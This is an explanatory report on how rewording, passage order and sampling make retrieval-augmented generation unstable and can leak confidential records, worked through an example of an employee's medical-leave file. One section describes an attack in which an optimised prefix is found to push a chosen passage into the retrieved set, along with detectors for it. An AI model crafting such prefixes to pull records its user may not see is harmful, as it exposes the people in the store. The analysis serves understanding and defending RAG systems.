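# Prompt sensitivity in retrieval-augmented generation and the disclosure of confidential data

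## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what is prompt sensitivity?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a system fetches passages from a document store, an indexed collection of texts, and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model uses both to write its answer. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it did not learn in training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. Training does not cover later events, and many companies cannot retrain the model they use because the supplier keeps its internals closed. With RAG, they can still put their own documents in a store and change them at any time.

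Prompt sensitivity is how much a system's output changes when someone rewords the input without changing its meaning, beyond the variation seen when the same input is repeated. In a RAG system, rewording can change which passages are retrieved, and it can also change the model's answer when the passages are the same. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes retrieval as an additional layer of inconsistency for this reason. If the store holds documents that only some people may read, rewording may determine whether someone receives information they are not authorized to see.

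### One query, from store to answer

Suppose a company runs an assistant for its staff. Someone indexed the whole human resources (HR) drive, so the document store unintentionally includes personnel files that only the HR department may read, along with the leave policy, which everyone may read. The policy allows up to twelve weeks of medical leave. The file of an engineer, Maria Keller, contains the sentence "Maria took nine weeks of medical leave in spring for treatment of depression." Her colleague Tom, who has no access to personnel files, asks the assistant, "How long can I stay on medical leave?"

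Before Tom asks anything, an indexing program prepares the store by splitting each document into passages, which many papers call chunks. The system later fetches each passage as a unit. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, with some overlap between neighbouring passages. Tang and colleagues point out that such cuts can interrupt a text in mid-thought. In a personnel file, they also separate a passage on page four from the "Confidential" stamp on page one, unless the program stores the stamp with the passage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends storing headings, timestamps and authorship with each passage as metadata.

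The retriever ranks the passages against the query and returns the best k of them, the "top k". One family of retrievers matches keywords, usually with a scoring formula called BM25. BM25 scores each passage on the query words it contains, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and discounts long passages. Keyword retrieval takes little compute, and Tang and colleagues consider it often the safer choice for identifiers and proper names. However, it misses paraphrases, so it cannot connect Tom's "medical leave" with a paragraph that mentions only "sickness absence".

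Dense retrieval can make that connection. An embedding model turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) uses a small model that produces 384 numbers per passage. When Tom's query arrives, the system embeds it too and scores each passage by how well the two lists agree, typically by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The search is fast because the system needs to embed the passages only once, but it loses some precision because the embedding model never processes query and passage together. Many systems use hybrid retrieval, which runs both kinds of retriever and merges the two rankings.

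The number k is usually small. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) mainly uses five in its experiments, and Muthyam tried two to five. When k is five, only the top five passages can influence the answer, so a slight shift in the scores can replace the fifth passage with the sixth. Maria's sentence shares the words "medical leave" with Tom's query and deals with the same subject, so it could plausibly rank in the top five under either method.

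Operators can add steps before and after retrieval. Before the search, a language model may rewrite the query, split it into simpler ones, or draft a hypothetical answer to use as the query, on the theory that documents resemble answers more than questions. After the search, a reranker may reorder the candidates. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes the reranker as a second model that processes the query and each passage jointly, which is more accurate than comparing embeddings but requires more computation. The next step is packing, which Muthyam treats as a separate step. The passages have to fit within a length limit, so some that the retriever returned may be dropped.

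What remains goes to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. In the notation of Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, the whole path comes to

y = G(q, R(q, D))

where q is the query, D the store, R the retriever, G the generator and y the answer. Their D is a single store that mixes public sources with private ones such as a hospital's patient records, much like the company's. The query appears twice in the formula, and nothing in it stands for the person asking.

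### Where wording enters

Tom controls only the query. Its wording affects which passages the retriever returns and how the reranker, if there is one, orders them. The generator then receives the query as the question to answer.

The operator controls the system prompt and the template. The system prompt gives the generator standing instructions, such as "You are the staff assistant. Be brief. Do not reveal personal information about employees." The template joins the passages to the query. Muthyam's template puts the passages after the word "Context", followed by the question and the instruction "Answer briefly using only the context". It also gives the generator a fixed reply for cases where the answer is missing. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking* uses a template that asks for an answer based on the context, but it doesn't say "only" or provide a reply for those cases. A generator that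 finds nothing useful in the passages is therefore freer to answer from its training. Tom sees neither the system prompt nor the template, and would not know if the operator changed one of them.

In a fixed pipeline, the system prompt and the template affect only the answer, because the retriever finishes before they are used. In agentic systems, as Tang and colleagues explain, the model itself decides during the task whether to search, what query to use and when to stop. The operator's wording can therefore also influence which passages are retrieved. A query rewriter has a similar effect, since it follows its own instructions.

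### Rewording, optimised perturbation and chance

If Tom's question gets two different answers, there are several possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

He may have reworded it. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, built a collection of such changes, with six machine-made variants of each question and further rewrites by twelve people. Applied to Tom's question, the six forms look roughly like this:

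| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Informal | hey, how long can i be off on medical leave? |
| Hard to read | For what duration may medical leave on my part be sustained? |
| Statement | I want to know how long I can stay on medical leave. |
| Command | Tell me how long I can stay on medical leave. |
| Misspelt | How long can I sty on medcal leav? |
| Ungrammatical | How long I can staying on medical leave? |

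In practice, all of these count as rewordings because a human reader would give them the same reply. Some cases are less clear. "How long can people stay on medical leave?" is probably still the same question. "How long do people stay on medical leave?" differs by one word, but it is about what Tom's colleagues have actually done, so Maria's file is a fair match for it. When a disclosure follows a small edit, it is worth checking whether the edit kept the meaning before blaming prompt sensitivity.

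An optimised perturbation is text that somebody finds by search and adds to a query to push the system towards a chosen result. It need not keep the query's meaning or even be readable. In *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for a short prefix that moves the query's embedding towards a target passage and away from the correct one. They start from the words that matter most to the target's embedding, swap tokens, and keep the swaps that help until the target is in the top k and the correct passage is not. No employee would type such a prefix by accident, so these experiments provide little evidence about ordinary use. They also apply only partly to document theft, because Hu and colleagues wanted to cause wrong answers and their search requires having the target passage already, whereas somebody after Maria's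 file would have to guess its text.

Tom may also get a different answer without changing anything. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Operators can set the "temperature" to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token, but answers from hosted models still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the software picks, and the later tokens depend on that pick.

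Retrieval is easier to make repeatable. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, found that index searches can return identical results on every run if the settings are fixed. But when they added new documents to an index, these displaced some of the earlier results. At Tom's company, where HR files new documents every week, the same question may retrieve different passages on Monday and Friday, even without any rewording or randomness.

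*Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) makes the same distinction between inconsistency from randomness and inconsistency from paraphrase. One trial per wording cannot separate the two. If the assistant mentions Maria after the informal version but not after the original, the wording may be the cause, or the assistant might also have mentioned her on a third run of the original. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore sample the unchanged prompt repeatedly to measure how much the output varies by chance.

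### Exposure and leak

"Sensitive" has two meanings in this subject. A system is sensitive to wording if its output changes with the wording, and a document is sensitive if it holds information that the wrong person should not see. This report uses "confidential data" for the second meaning, to refer to personal or business information in the document store that the person asking is not entitled to receive. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers, distinguishes private information, such as a medical history, from confidential information that parties have agreed to keep secret, such as a company's internal projects. It then treats the two together, as this report does.

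Whether data is confidential depends on who asks for it. The sentence about Maria's nine weeks is an ordinary working record for the HR officer who handles her leave, and Maria may read it too, but for Tom it is confidential. This idea goes back to *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), which ties privacy to the norms of the context in which information moves. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) lists the five parameters this theory uses to describe a flow of information: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. Replacing the HR officer with Tom changes only the recipient, but that is enough to make a proper disclosure improper.

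Purpose can also affect whether a disclosure is appropriate, even when the recipient stays the same. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which may be appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request. The text of a document does not contain these norms, and somebody has to set them. Thornton and colleagues note that even a health privacy law may not specify which nurse in a clinic may read which patient's record. In their view, an accountable person or body should make that decision.

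An exposure occurs when a confidential passage is retrieved and reaches the generator. A leak occurs when the answer reveals confidential data to someone not entitled to it. If Tom's query brings Maria's sentence to the generator and the assistant replies "up to twelve weeks", there is an exposure but no leak. If the assistant adds that Maria Keller took nine weeks for depression, there is also a leak. A leak does not require copied text or even a name. "One engineer on your team was off for nine weeks this spring" may be enough for Tom to work out who it was. If the retriever finds the passage but the packing step drops it, there is no exposure.

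Bodea and colleagues have a similar pair of terms, "retrieved chunk leakage" and "answer leakage", but both of theirs extend to what the system's response reveals. Drawing the boundary at the generator's input makes it possible to say which component failed. A retriever that ranks by relevance alone will fetch whatever suits the query, including what the asker may not see, a failure that Thornton and colleagues call over-retrieval. The generator cannot disclose a record it never received. Leaving aside earlier conversations and stored answers, which can carry confidential data forward, the chance of a leak from the store is therefore a product:

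P(leak) = P(exposure) × P(leak, given exposure)

Suppose one in ten ways of asking about medical leave retrieves Maria's sentence, and the generator repeats it one time in five when it is retrieved. If Tom's colleagues used all the phrasings equally often, about one query in fifty would reveal her illness. The wording of a query can change both rates, but in a fixed pipeline the wording of the system prompt can change only how often the generator repeats the sentence. An instruction not to reveal personal information therefore doesn't prevent Maria's file from reaching the generator.

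## Why does rewording change which passages are retrieved?

With a dense retriever, rewording Tom's question slightly changes its embedding and the score of every passage in the store. Most of these changes have no effect, because only the order of the scores matters. But for a passage close to the cut at k, a tiny change in score can determine whether the generator receives it.

Suppose Tom's assistant retrieves five passages and four paragraphs of the leave policy hold the first four places securely. The scores around the cut might then look like this (the figures are invented):

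| Passage | "How long can I stay on medical leave?" | "hey, how long can i be off on medical leave?" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy paragraph on returning part-time | 0.612 (rank 5) | 0.609 (rank 6) |
| Maria's nine weeks, from her personnel file | 0.607 (rank 6) | 0.611 (rank 5) |

Neither score moved by more than 0.004, but Maria's sentence is retrieved only with the second wording. Passing it to the generator counts as an exposure.

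### How far the query has to move

Write q for the query's embedding, and a and b for the embeddings of two passages. Each passage's score is the sum of products described earlier, which is called the dot product and written a·q. If passage a is ahead, its lead is

g = a·q − b·q = (a − b)·q

Rewording moves the query's embedding from q to q + Δq. The passages' embeddings stay where they are, because the system computed them when it built the index. The new lead is

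g′ = (a − b)·(q + Δq) = g + (a − b)·Δq

The lead therefore changes by exactly (a − b)·Δq. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product is never greater than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Writing ‖ ‖ for length, passage a is certain to stay ahead if

g > ‖a − b‖ · ‖Δq‖

In the example, the lead is 0.005. Suppose the two passages' embeddings are 0.6 apart. If all embeddings have length 1, as is common, this corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the passages are fairly alike. Dividing 0.005 by 0.6 gives about 0.008. A shift in the query's embedding shorter than this cannot change the order, but a slightly longer one can reverse it if it points from a towards b. Since the query's embedding has length 1, a shift of less than one percent of its length is enough.

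The same five passages are retrieved if this condition holds for every pair of one passage inside the top five and one outside it. *PAGR* (2026) and *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) prove a simpler condition. If no score changes by more than ε, the top k stay the same whenever the gap between the scores at ranks k and k + 1 is more than 2ε, since at worst the upper passage loses ε and the lower one gains ε. For embeddings of length 1, *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) shows that no score can change by more than ‖Δq‖. The simpler condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores that the scores of similar passages tend to rise and fall together, which preserves their order. With a gap of 0.005, it guarantees the same top k only when ‖Δq‖ is below 0.0025.

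*Query Expansion Should Be Coordinated* (2026) measured the angle between the embeddings of queries and their expanded versions. Over 11,327 comparisons on seven datasets, the average angle was 12° and the largest was 28°. For embeddings of length 1, 12° is a shift of 0.21, about 25 times the 0.008 in the example. Plain rewording probably moves a query less, because expansion adds material to it.

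A shift of 0.21 still wouldn't reverse every close pair, because the condition describes the worst case. Only the part of the shift along the line between the two passages affects their order. In a space of 384 dimensions, like that of the small embedding model in Muthyam's experiments, a shift in a random direction typically has only about a twentieth of its length along any given line. A random shift of 0.21 would change the lead in the example by around 0.006 and reverse the order about one time in five. A random shift a tenth as long would almost never reverse it. But rewordings aren't random. Changing "stay on medical leave" to "be off" plausibly moves the query towards passages about people who were absent, and so towards Maria's file. The condition can therefore show that a ranking is safe, but not how often an unsafe one will change.

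It also doesn't show whether the retrieved passages are the right ones. *PAGR* points out that an embedding model with a systematic bias can be perfectly stable. An assistant that retrieved Maria's file for every version of Tom's question would have no prompt sensitivity at this step, but would expose her file every time.

### Why the gaps are small

Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence on real gaps, although they studied quantization rather than rewording. Operators often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. This shifts the embeddings slightly without changing the words, so it isolates the effect of a small shift.

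One experiment applied 4-bit quantization only to the model that embeds the queries. The index and the generator were unchanged, and the generator always took the most probable token, so any change in an answer had to come from retrieval. On 2,255 questions over 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, between 24% and 32% of the answers changed, depending on the rounding method, while the share of exactly correct answers fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. With the simplest method, 731 answers changed, of which 106 went from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have missed most of these changes. The experiment tested a single pipeline and does not show whether 4-bit rounding moves a query's embedding more or less than a typical paraphrase does.

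They attribute the small gaps to training. A classifier learns by comparing the correct class with every other class, so the correct one ends up well ahead. A retriever learns by comparing the correct passage with a sample of wrong ones, which doesn't separate the best passage in a particular store from the second best. At 4 bits, the top two results were close enough that rounding could change which came first in 94–100% of retrieval queries, compared with 9–26% of classification inputs.

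The score gaps are even smaller further down the ranking. When Zhou and colleagues quantized a model that finds images from captions, the first result changed for about 25% of captions, but the set of the first five changed for 88%. A confidential passage can reach the generator without ranking first, so the gap that matters for exposure is the one between the last passage retrieved and the first one left out.

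The contents of the store also matter. *RARE* (2026) found that passages overlap far more in legal, financial and patent collections than in general Wikipedia text, and that retrieval got worse as passages became more alike. Size alone seems to matter less. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged a collection of financial posts from 1,000 to 57,638, rounding changed the first result for about 42% of queries at both sizes. When they enlarged a collection of photographs with more pictures of the same kinds of scene, the rate rose from 23% to 39%. An HR drive with hundreds of leave letters written from one template is more like the photograph collection than the financial posts.

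Two near-duplicates usually have close scores, but ‖a − b‖ is also small, so rewording the query shifts both scores by similar amounts. If they do swap ranks, the answer often stays the same because both contain the same facts. Confidential data is an exception. The blank template for a leave letter and the copy addressed to Maria may differ only in a name, some dates and a diagnosis, but only the template is safe to show Tom.

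Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, offers a more general explanation. Similarities between random vectors cluster more tightly around zero as the number of dimensions grows, so the gaps between the top candidates shrink. However, the experiments use synthetic data, and the embeddings of real documents are far from random. The argument also doesn't fully explain the effect of rewording, because the same concentration means that a random shift of fixed length changes each score less in higher dimensions. The explanation from training has more support because it rests on measurements of models in use.

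### Typos, synonyms and word order

A keyword retriever has no embedding to shift. Its scores change in jumps, when a word stops matching or a new one starts. The same edit can therefore affect the two kinds of retriever quite differently:

| Change to the query | Keyword retriever (BM25) | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | The word matches nothing, but the other words count as before | The word breaks into unusual fragments, which shift the whole embedding |
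| Synonym | Passages with the old word lose score and passages with the new one gain it | The embedding shifts, ideally only a little |
| Word order | No effect | The embedding shifts by an amount that depends on the model |
| Padding | Every added word can match irrelevant passages | The embedding shifts, but the main topic usually still dominates |

*What the Query Remembers* (2026) found that, of ten systems used to search for classical Arabic poems, BM25 was the only one whose success depended more on shared words than on similar embeddings.

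*Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) explains how typos affect a dense retriever. The embedding model splits unfamiliar words into fragments that it knows. If someone adds a "d" to the end of "robustness", the model still gets the fragments "robust" and "ness" and can largely recover from the typo. A wrong letter in the middle of a word may leave no recognisable fragments. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas gave each word of a question a 20% chance of a typo and measured how often one of the top five passages contained the answer. The rate fell from 67% to 50%. It fell to 39% when they put typos only in phrases that the question shared with the correct passage, which were typically names. Typos also did more harm in words that were rare in the training data.

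Typos matter for personnel files because people usually search for them by name. A dense retriever treats a misspelt "Maria Keller" as a rare word and splits it into odd fragments, while BM25 doesn't match it at all unless the software corrects spelling. The typo probably makes her file less likely to be retrieved, but it could also bring up the file of a colleague with a similar name.

Newer embedding models handle typos better. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis et al., 2026) compared older models with ones built from large language models, scoring the quality of the top ten results before and after adding a single typo to one word of each query. On MS MARCO, a collection of short web searches, the typo lowered the older Contriever model's score by about 42%. Three general-purpose models built from language models lost only 6–12%. Two others tuned for difficult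 reasoning questions lost about 27%, so a newer or more specialised model is not necessarily more robust to typos.

Synonyms remain a problem for all of them. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered the models' scores by 22–27% on the same collection, while paraphrasing the whole query lowered them by 13–20%. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) similarly found larger differences among four dense retrievers with synonyms and stray unrelated words than with paraphrases. Synonyms may have the larger effect, even though a paraphrase changes more words, partly because the synonyms are poor. Li and colleagues took them automatically from word lists, and one of their examples reads "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". A person would not write that, so some of the measured loss comes from damage to the question itself. The figures for paraphrases are probably closer to what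 a company would see, although paraphrasing also introduces mistakes.

Rewording also seems to affect short queries more than long ones. Paraphrasing lowered scores by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where questions average 18 words, compared with six on MS MARCO. Li and colleagues suggest that a long question contains enough redundant information that changing a few words does little harm. If they are right, employees who type three or four keywords into an assistant will get less stable results than those who write full sentences.

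BM25 ignores word order, so "Did Maria report Tom?" and "Did Tom report Maria?" get identical scores even though they are different questions. Dense retrievers can distinguish them, but their results can also shift when a change of order doesn't affect the meaning. When Li and colleagues swapped two random words in questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Contriever lost only about 3%, but several newer models lost more, possibly because many language models process text from left to right, so moving one word changes how the model represents every word after it. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by converting a small model to process text in both directions. It improved only slightly, so the cause remains uncertain.

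*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of retriever on the same changes. Typos harmed BM25 less than they harmed the dense retrievers, while padding harmed it more. A more formal tone had the least effect on either kind. One padded query turns a short question about the dates of the Cannes film festival into a long sentence that mentions professionals, the globe and a picturesque city, and each of those words can raise the BM25 score of an irrelevant passage. On a collection of biomedical articles, padding harmed BM25 even more than misspelling a quarter of the words did.

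In hybrid retrieval, one ranking can make up for a weakness in the other, which helps Tom find the leave policy however he phrases his question. But it can also help his query retrieve Maria's file, because some merging methods keep any passage that ranks near the top of either list.

### When the system decides whether to search

The systems described so far search on every query. In an adaptive system, the model searches only when it seems to need outside information, so rewording a query can switch retrieval on or off.

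Jang and colleagues tested two designs. The first, DRAGIN, monitors the model's token probabilities as it writes, along with its attention weights, which indicate how much each token influences later ones. The system searches if the resulting measure of uncertainty passes a threshold. Like the cutoff at k, this threshold is a hard one, so a rewording that makes the model slightly more confident can prevent the search. In the second design, Search-o1, the model can write a search query at any point in its reasoning, with no numerical threshold. Whether it searches depends on which tokens it generates next, and those depend on the wording of the question.

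In one 32-billion-parameter model, at least one of two human rewrites changed the decision about whether to search for up to 55% of questions. The model sometimes searches for something it could have answered from memory, which wastes computation, and sometimes answers from memory when it needed to search. The second error happened in up to 9.4% of cases with misspelt questions. Garbled questions don't reliably make a model more cautious.

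Wording also affects what the model searches for later. In one example, the question was which of two films had the director who was born earlier. The model's first two searches were almost the same for the original question and a human rewrite, and the third differed somewhat. By the fourth, the model working from the rewrite was searching for the director of an unrelated Korean film and no longer found useful documents. Across the rewrites, the more the later searches drifted from the original ones, the more the retrieved documents differed (a correlation of −0.75 between search similarity and document divergence). Shorter rewrites tended to drift more, but that relationship was weak.

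The number of searches also changed. For one model using Search-o1 on multi-step questions, it differed from the original by about 80% on average. The measure does not separate the effect of wording from variation between repeated runs, so some of this difference may be chance.

These experiments used Wikipedia and public questions, but the mechanism applies to Tom's assistant. The chance of an exposure now has two parts:

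P(exposure) = P(search) × P(confidential passage retrieved, given a search)

If Tom asks how long people can generally stay on medical leave, the model may answer from what it learned about employment law, without retrieving any files. If he asks about "our" medical leave, it is more likely to search. It may also search several times, and each search could retrieve Maria's sentence. If each search had an independent 10% chance of retrieving it, four searches would have a 34% chance of retrieving it at least once. A rewording that leads the model to search more often can therefore increase exposure even if each search is no riskier.

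### Prefixes chosen to change the ranking

Ordinary rewording moves a query without targeting any particular passage. In 2024, Hu and colleagues showed that a short prefix can be chosen to move a query toward a particular passage, using a method they call gradient-guided prompt perturbation.

For one of the embedding models, the search minimises

L = 1 − cos(t, q′) + λ·cos(c, q′)

where q′ is the embedding of the prefix and question together, t is the embedding of the target passage, c is that of the correct passage, and cos is cosine similarity. The weight λ sets how much it matters to move away from the correct passage, and is normally 1. The other three models use a similar formula based on distance. With λ at 1 and all embeddings of length 1, the formula becomes 1 − (t − c)·q′. Minimising it makes the target's lead over the correct passage as large as possible, so the search looks for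 a shift along the line between the two passages. That is the worst-case direction in the stability condition above.

The program starts the prefix with the target's most influential words, which it finds by masking each word in turn and measuring how far the embedding moves. It then picks promising replacements using the model's gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the loss. Starting with influential words seems to be important. On one embedding model, the new method got the target into the top ten in 30–59% of cases, while two existing attack methods that Hu and colleagues adapted for comparison did so in only 3–7%.

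They tested the method on four datasets of 1,000 entries each, covering film professionals, basketball players, books and Nobel prize winners. The prefixes were five tokens long for three of the embedding models and ten for the fourth:

| Embedding model | Prefix length | Target passage in the top ten, across the four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 5 tokens | 60–89% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 tokens | 30–59% |
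| Qwen-7B | 5 tokens | 46–65% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 10 tokens | 20–72% |

These figures show that a few tokens can redirect retrieval, but they are a poor estimate of the risk to a current system. The attacker needs the embedding model's gradients, which requires a copy of the model. Many embedding models are free to download, but others are available only through a supplier's interface. Also, GPT-J, Mistral and Qwen are text generators that had not been trained for retrieval. Hu and colleagues made embeddings by averaging the models' internal states, and on the film data, GPT-J found the correct passage in the top ten for only 51.5% of the original questions. SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the only one of the four built for retrieval, found it for 97–100%.

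Before testing the prefixes, Hu and colleagues also removed the questions for which retrieval had already failed. This is reasonable for measuring how often a prefix makes a working query fail, but it means the 89% for GPT-J on film data applies to roughly half of the questions. The entries follow fixed templates, with the same phrases in the same order, so the passages are probably closer together than they would be in a varied collection.

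The same work presents two detectors. When a prefix shifts a query's embedding, it also changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing the text. The simpler detector, ACT, applies logistic regression to the last layer's activations. The other, SATe, uses attention weights from all layers and needs far more computation. For each dataset, Hu and colleagues took 100 questions with an optimised prefix and 100 with a harmless prefix made of key words from the correct passage. They trained the detectors on 60% of these questions and tested them on the rest.

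ACT achieved an AUROC between 86% and 100%. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked query higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. The results are strong for such a simple method, but the test was easy in some respects. The harmless queries did not include ordinary typos or clumsy phrasing, and the attackers did not try to evade the detector. Each test set was also small, with only 80 queries, half of them attacks. In one typical case, ACT caught about 95% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless queries. If only one query in a thousand were an attack, the same rates would produce about sixty false alarms for each real one.

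No one seems to have independently tested the attack or the detector since. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists the method among attacks that alter the query and describes the detector as a secondary contribution. The nearest later evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who used gradients to write documents that would rank highly for many queries. These attacks largely failed against retrievers whose internals the attacker could not access. This evidence is indirect because the attacks changed documents rather than queries, but it suggests that a prefix built on one embedding model may not work on another.

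## Why can the answer change when the passages do not?

Suppose two wordings of Tom's question retrieve the same five passages, including Maria's sentence. The assistant may still answer one wording with "up to twelve weeks" and mention Maria in its answer to the other. The generator computes every token of the answer from the whole prompt, so the phrasing of the question, the order of the passages and the operator's instructions can all affect the answer. What the model learned in training can affect it too.

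### How a small difference grows

The generator computes a score s for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their scores:

p(a) / p(b) = exp(s(a) − s(b))

Say the assistant has already written "You can stay on medical leave for up to twelve weeks". The probabilities of the next token might look like this (the figures are invented):

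| Next token | After the original question | After the informal version |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Comma | 0.39 | 0.41 |

With the original question, the full stop leads the comma by only 0.05 in score, so any larger shift towards the comma reverses the order. The answer can end after a full stop, but after a comma the sentence has to continue. With Maria's file in the prompt, it could continue with "and one engineer took nine weeks this spring", so the choice of punctuation mark can change what the rest of the answer is about.

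Setting the temperature to 0 makes answers more repeatable, but it can also make them more sensitive to rewording. In this example, the software would always choose the full stop for the original question and the comma for the informal one. If it drew tokens at random instead, the chance of a comma would rise only from 39% to 41%.

Longer answers have more places where this can happen. If a rewording had an independent 1% chance of changing each token, about 40% of 50-token answers would have at least one changed token. Most such changes are harmless. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) sent a DeepSeek model the same prompt with the same retrieved documents twice for each of 400 questions. The two answers differed in wording about 75% of the time and in meaning 11% of the time. Ning and Li left the temperature at the supplier's default, so random sampling probably explains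 much of the variation.

If near-ties cause the instability, answers should be steadier when the model is more confident. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found this correlation on 11 classification tasks. *Rethinking Hallucinations* found that methods for detecting false answers mostly detect inconsistent answers rather than wrong ones. In one of its examples, a model chose the same unsuitable antibiotic for a pregnant patient regardless of the order of the options.

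### The order of the passages

Most systems put the passages into the prompt in ranked order, so rewording the query can change their order even when the system retrieves the same five. Order matters because, in a model that processes text from left to right, earlier passages affect how the model represents later ones, but not the reverse. Many models also give extra weight to text at the beginning and end of the prompt.

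In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of passage order using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. They gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct five Wikipedia passages, kept the one containing the answer in a fixed position and rearranged the other four. The temperature was close to 0 and the passages totalled fewer than 1,000 tokens, so neither randomness nor a very long prompt can explain the results. Rearranging produced a wrong answer in 51% of cases when the passage containing the answer came first, 71% when it came second, and 82–86% when it came third or later.

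These figures seem to be for the worst of many passage orders rather than a typical one. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the passages, the accuracy of six other methods on the same dataset fell by only 1 to 6 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the answers diverge. For each question, they ran the model on all 120 orders of the five passages and recorded its internal state just before the first token of the answer. States that led to different answers were mixed together in the early layers but separated into groups in the later layers. The researchers then generated an answer from the most central state of each group and checked whether it matched the answers of the rest of the group. The match, measured by F1, was 69% at layer 8 and 84% at layer 32, the last layer. Much of the divergence therefore happens inside the network, before the model has written anything.

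In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect on average accuracy. When they moved a single relevant passage through five positions among weakly related ones, a small Qwen model's accuracy stayed between 79% and 83%, and was highest with the passage at either end. With five passages returned by a retriever, no arrangement did significantly better than random shuffling. The two results are compatible, because gains and losses can cancel out in the average, as they did with quantization.

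Cuconasu and colleagues also tested "hard distractors", passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer. When no passage contained the answer, the model was more likely to answer anyway if the hard distractor was at the beginning or end (36–44%) than in the middle (28–34%). Maria's sentence is like a hard distractor for Tom's question because it is about medical leave and gives a number of weeks but doesn't state the limit. If a rewording moves her sentence from third place to first, it may well have more influence on the answer.

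More recent models are steadier, but not immune. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models in May 2026, using six orderings of the same evidence for each question. They counted how often at least one ordering changed the answer:

| Model | Reordered documents | Reordered short passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 8% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 24% |
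| ChatGPT 5.5 | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 29% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 41% | 72% |

The prompt instructed every model to read all the evidence before answering, but this evidently did not remove the effect. Some of these changes are due to chance. Paruchuri and colleagues repeated the same ordering only for the two Gemini models. For those models, reordering changed clearly more answers than repetition did. They had no such baseline for the Claude and OpenAI models, whose temperature they could not set to 0. They also compared short answers as text, so two wordings of the same fact could count as a change.

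### The format and wording of instructions

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) showed that even a prompt's layout could affect a model's accuracy. For each of 53 classification tasks, the study compared ten random formats that differed only in details such as capital letters, spacing and the separator after a label like "Passage". The median gap between the best and worst accuracy on a task was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so an operator who changes the model should test the template again.

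Newer models still showed large gaps two years later. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 characters as separators between the worked examples in a prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an "@". The average was 69%, so the question mark was an outlier. In a simpler lookup task, the better separators increased the model's attention to the tokens it needed, which suggests how a character with no meaning can affect the answer.

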